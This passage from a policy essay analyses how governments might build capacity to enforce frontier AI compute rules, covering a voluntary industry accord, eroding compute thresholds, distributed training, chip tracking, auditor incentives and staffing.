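Defenders of the accord argue that those who build the technology should be responsible for its safety. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord says that the companies would take these measures whether or not a law required them, and that it may make sense to turn the measures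 into law as the technology develops.

There is a reasonable case for this order, since companies can begin at once, their engineers know the systems better than any official does, and a statute written too early could require the wrong tests. Britain used a similar argument in 2023, but it hired public experts while it waited. The accord gives the government no new experts, so it will not have prepared officials to judge the audits if Congress later makes them compulsory.

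The federal government retains some scrutiny of AI developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. CAISI can still test models, but none of these measures gives officials the power to inspect a developer that refuses.

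### What came first?

The EU had market power before it had the staff to enforce AI rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Companies accept EU rules because they want to sell to a very large market. Most of the developers that bear the cost are American or Chinese, which weakened the domestic opposition that Olson would predict, although France, with its own developer in Mistral, resisted strict rules. These conditions did little to supply the engineers needed for enforcement, because nobody had to show that the law was enforceable before passing it.

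Britain acted mainly out of concern for security, but it also hoped for a leading role in international AI policy. Both main parties took the danger seriously, and a small team was cheap. Legislators in California and New York could act because so many developers are based in California and do business in New York. But these companies are also important to both states' economies, and both governors obtained weaker laws than their legislatures had first passed. China had a strong political reason to supervise chatbots' output, and a regulator with the staff and established practices to do it.

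None of these authorities began in response to an AI disaster. The EU had already fixed its enforcement date, and had most likely requested its extra posts, before the incidents of July 2026 gave the AI Office specific events to ask about. In Washington, companies responded to that summer's events with promises, but the federal government did not create a public inspectorate, perhaps because officials had no existing law or agency to use and the president thought regulation would slow American developers down.

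## How does AI computing power change the calculation?

The new authorities in Brussels, London and Sacramento supervise a technology that changes within months. Besley and Persson's original model assumes that capacity never wears out, which is nearly true of a tax office. But an inspectorate that can find training runs above 10^25 FLOP may become less useful within a few years, because developers may be able to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, on a cluster too small for anyone to notice.

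### How fast does a threshold wear out?

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same performance with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, performance that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach today will take 3 × 10^24 next year.

Nobody knows well how fast the computation needed to reach a given AI ability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the decline at a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected published estimates from about 1.1 to 300 and offered a best guess of 10, with the caveat that this guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less computation than any before, and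 fitted a line through them for each level. The median line gave a factor of 16, and a weighted average gave 60.

If the number of chips needed for a run fell to a tenth, from 10,000 to 1,000, satellites would usually no longer be able to find it. The last column of the table shows how long this fall would take at each rate. Brackets show 80% intervals.

| Estimate | Annual factor | Time until a tenth of the computation is enough |
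|---|---|---|
| 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

MIRI campaigns for a treaty against large training runs, and fast progress makes its case more urgent. Its method also relies on very few models for each line. Epoch AI notes that such lines have occasionally produced absurd rates, including 30,000 a year, and that developers can tune models to do well on the tests. But Epoch AI's own guess is not far from MIRI's, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

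*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from other studies left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs grow, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large developers would then gain much more from algorithmic progress than someone with a small hidden cluster.

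This is only partly reassuring. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large runs rest on extrapolating to 10^23. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to spot in satellite images, but it would be about a million times larger than the largest experiment. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress.

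The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more developers cross a fixed threshold each year with models that are no longer exceptional. Models below the threshold also become more capable. A regulator has to raise the threshold to supervise only the leading developers, and Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If the regulator wants to catch every model above a certain level of danger, it has to lower the threshold and search for smaller sites.

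Limits on compute would do little to slow the algorithmic progress that erodes them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100 chips. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well, and enforcing that would require officials to interview scientists about their work. No government has built that capacity for AI, and courts in many democracies would probably limit it.

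### Ways around a training limit

A developer can also stay below a limit by dividing a training run. Chips normally exchange data constantly during training, so companies put them in one place. But the makers of INTELLECT-1 trained the model over the internet, synchronising the computers only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns of "compute structuring", in which a customer spreads a run over several cloud companies so that each sees only an unremarkable job. This is hard to detect unless the companies share information.

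So far, distributed training threatens a strict limit, such as a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, more than a looser one, such as the EU's threshold. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models across continents, but these had at most 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects large developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread training runs across multiple sites.

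Governments can close some gaps cheaply by drafting rules better. Past rules and proposals have defined a cluster by its speed alone. About 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips are as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model and need less contact with other sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

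Computation after the main training run is harder to limit. Developers can improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, or let it reason for longer before it answers. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities while using 3% as much training computation.

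Enforcement capacity would lose value most sharply if a dangerous model were released. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train and then run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors who can find large training runs would be of little use against a released model.

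### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold below which an enforcement policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks and look for the breaking point of each.

Inspectors can monitor known chips at any threshold, because in the worst case they can cut the power. Officials can also track new chips at almost any threshold, as long as only a handful of factories make them. As the threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, at around 10,000 H100s, the limit in the satellite study described earlier.

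Much of the difficulty of enforcement comes from the number of buildings to check. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run 100. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a data center of that smaller size.

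If officials track every new chip from the factory, they need to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. Tracking is worth more the sooner it starts, because each year without it adds to the number of chips that inspectors may later have to find without its help.

### What delay costs

Suppose that a capacity costs 100 and yields 50 a year once it is ready. It has a 90% chance of surviving politically each year, and the government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. A benefit one year away is then worth 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, of the same benefit today. If the capacity also loses 30% of its usefulness each year from the start of construction, this factor falls to 0.855 × 0.7, or about 0.6. With q for the factor and d for the years until the capacity is ready:

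present value = 50 × q^d ÷ (1 − q)

| Ready | Keeps its usefulness | Loses 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 345 | 125 |
| After one year | 295 | 75 |
| After two years | 252 | 45 |
| After five and a half years | 146 | 7 |

A durable capacity is worth its cost of 100 in every row of the table. One that loses 30% a year is worth it only if the government can have it ready within about five months. With a two-year wait, the capacity is worth building only if it loses no more than about 14% a year.

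Political protection does not solve this problem, because a statute that protects an inspectorate for decades achieves little if its tools are obsolete in three years. Even if no successor could ever abolish the capacity, the value in the third row would rise only from 45 to 66, still well below the cost.

Regular updating can help more. If updates prevented the loss entirely, a government with a two-year wait could spend up to about 22 a year on them, starting in the first year, and the project would still be worthwhile. But updates need funding every year, and the IRS proved easiest to weaken through its annual budget.

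The 30% is an assumption, and parts of an inspectorate will lose value at different rates. Software that recognises data centers from their cooling equipment loses value as dangerous runs shrink. A right of entry or a record of who bought which chip should stay useful much longer, because neither depends on how many chips a violation takes.

### Work that companies can do for the state

A government can start enforcing its rules sooner by having others do part of the work. Cloud companies are the best prepared to help because they already keep usage records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for them: protecting models from theft, keeping records, checking what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. Banks do similar work against money laundering.

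A cloud company can estimate a customer's computation from its billing records, as the engineer did in the hypothetical case, and refine the estimate with readings from the chips and the network. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer who trains a model in stages at several companies may never reach the threshold at any one of them. If cloud companies reported customers only on reasonable suspicion, most customers' data would stay away from the government. A cloud company could not check what data a customer used without seeing the customer's files.

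Relying on cloud companies to report on their customers works least well for the developers that matter most. Google trains models in its own data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the cloud companies that serve them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They conclude that the government would need its own staff for spot checks and investigations, and probably new legislation, since existing US powers apply more easily to foreign customers than to American ones.

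On-chip mechanisms could also monitor privately owned data centers. Location checks, which the Chip Security Act would encourage, are fairly close to use. Meters that securely count a chip's operations are further off, and Ansari found no working prototype. One design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but a determined owner could attack them anywhere on its surface. Another design seals the chip in a case with a second processor that checks everything going in or out. The case is easier to protect than circuits spread across the chip, but engineers do not yet know how much the second processor would slow the chip.

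The security a meter needs depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, which existing protections can make expensive. A state could cut chips open in a laboratory, but opening thousands one by one would be impractical. It would do better to plant a weakness in the chips at the factory. A public body would therefore have to inspect the design, manage the digital keys and open sample chips to look for tampering. It would also have to investigate every chip that stopped reporting.

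By the earlier estimates, it would take five and a half to eight years for enough chips to have secure meters. In the worked example, an enforcement capacity that lost 30% of its value each year would be almost worthless by then. A meter should lose value more slowly because it counts operations whatever the threshold is, but chips made before meters were introduced would not have one.

### Who should pay the auditor?

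Illinois will require audits of AI developers, and the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

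Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking a limit. The factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

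The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. An auditor who knows that somebody may repeat the measurement has reason to be honest whoever pays. Honest reports might also have changed little if the factories had not feared the regulator, which could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

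The central fund and the random assignment would be easy to copy for AI, but repeat measurements would be harder. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney within an hour, whereas rechecking a training run requires the code, secure computers and specialists. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections and tests that destroy sample chips. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

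| Substitute | What it can do soon | What the state still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Identify large customers, estimate their computation, cut off access | Legal duties, spot checks, a way to combine records from several companies |
| On-chip mechanisms | Report a chip's approximate location | Secure keys, tests for tampering, investigators for silent chips |
| Outside auditors | Review safety procedures and declared training runs | Random assignment, a central fund, experts who repeat some checks, penalties |

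Delegation reduces the number of public inspectors needed more than it reduces the skill they need. Ten good engineers could recheck a sample of audits, which even a hundred clerks would be unable to do.

### Competing with the laboratories for staff

Those engineers are expensive. The ordinary US civil service pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Britain's higher pay has attracted specialists from AI companies, but the EU has struggled to recruit them.

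Better pay can improve recruitment without deterring people who care about public service. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican programme that randomly offered 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were at least as inclined towards public work, and more of them accepted the job. This result may not carry over to AI enforcement, because the posts were in community development and the higher wage was only a third more, while an AI laboratory may pay several times what a government does.

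Governments could afford to match much higher salaries for a small team. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s. But that would be more than a fifth of BIS's 2026 budget, and legislators may dislike paying officials more than they earn themselves. Still, Congress already lets bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission set their own higher pay scales.

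Staff departures weaken an inspectorate much as obsolete equipment does. If three in ten specialists leave each year without passing on what they know, the agency loses its usefulness at about the rate in the worked example. Some will leave for the companies they inspected, and the prospect of those jobs gives them a reason to be lenient beforehand. But a government that never hires people from the laboratories will have trouble understanding their work.

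### Few factories

The concentrated supply chain is a reason for governments to invest early, because concentration keeps chip tracking cheap. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not produce advanced AI chips today. Barnett recommends keeping the industry concentrated by controlling exports of chipmaking machines and encouraging small users to rent chips instead of buying them.

The supply chain may not stay concentrated, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari cites assessments of that industry that range from "generations behind" in key machinery to near parity with some recent Western designs. He also describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own development. A government that uses its control over the supply chain too aggressively could therefore lose that control sooner.

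The same concentration makes political opposition easier to organise, as Olson would predict. It also makes most countries dependent on the governments that host the factories and machine makers, and many will object on grounds of sovereignty.

### Build now or wait?

People also disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify building enforcement capacity. With the values used earlier, a government would build an inspectorate that is useful only in a crisis only if it put the chance of a common need above 40%. Legislators who put that chance at 60% and at 10% would reach opposite decisions, and no available evidence would settle their disagreement.

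Those who favour waiting can argue that compute thresholds may soon be a poor guide to danger. A government that buys equipment now may buy the wrong kind, and better methods may be cheaper in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, which would leave time to respond. They oppose policies that restrict who has powerful AI, because they consider such policies hard to enforce and believe they concentrate power. They would rather spend money on making society resilient, for instance by strengthening cyber defences.

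Barnett argues for acting early because some losses are permanent. He lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He rates five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model, and six others difficult to reverse. He also thinks nobody will recognise a point of no return before passing it. Barnett, who works for MIRI, assumes a much stricter regime than any government has adopted, so his list matters less to a government that only wants safety reports from developers.

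An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence of serious danger appears, and that a working inspectorate would then be worth 300. Building one costs 100, and a government that waits for the evidence before starting will have it two years late. The government could instead spend 20 now on preparation, such as chip records, a core team and tested methods, and then finish the inspectorate without delay for another 80 if the evidence appears. The table gives the expected gain after costs, leaving out discounting and political risk.

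| Choice | If two years' delay costs nothing | If it loses half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 50 | 50 |
| Wait for evidence | 100 | 25 |
| Prepare now, finish if needed | 90 | 90 |

If delay does no harm, waiting is best however likely the danger is. If delay loses half the benefit, preparing is better than waiting for anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 12%, but building a full inspectorate now is better than waiting only for those who put it above 40%. A moderate sceptic whose estimate falls between the two could therefore vote for preparation but not for a full inspectorate.

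Delay is probably quite harmful for compute enforcement, because nobody can go back and record the chips that have already changed hands, and a team needs time to learn the work. Governments therefore have reason to spend early on chip records, legal powers, staff and verification research, all of which should become outdated slowly. The case for waiting is stronger for specialised search equipment and for thresholds that only a new statute can change.
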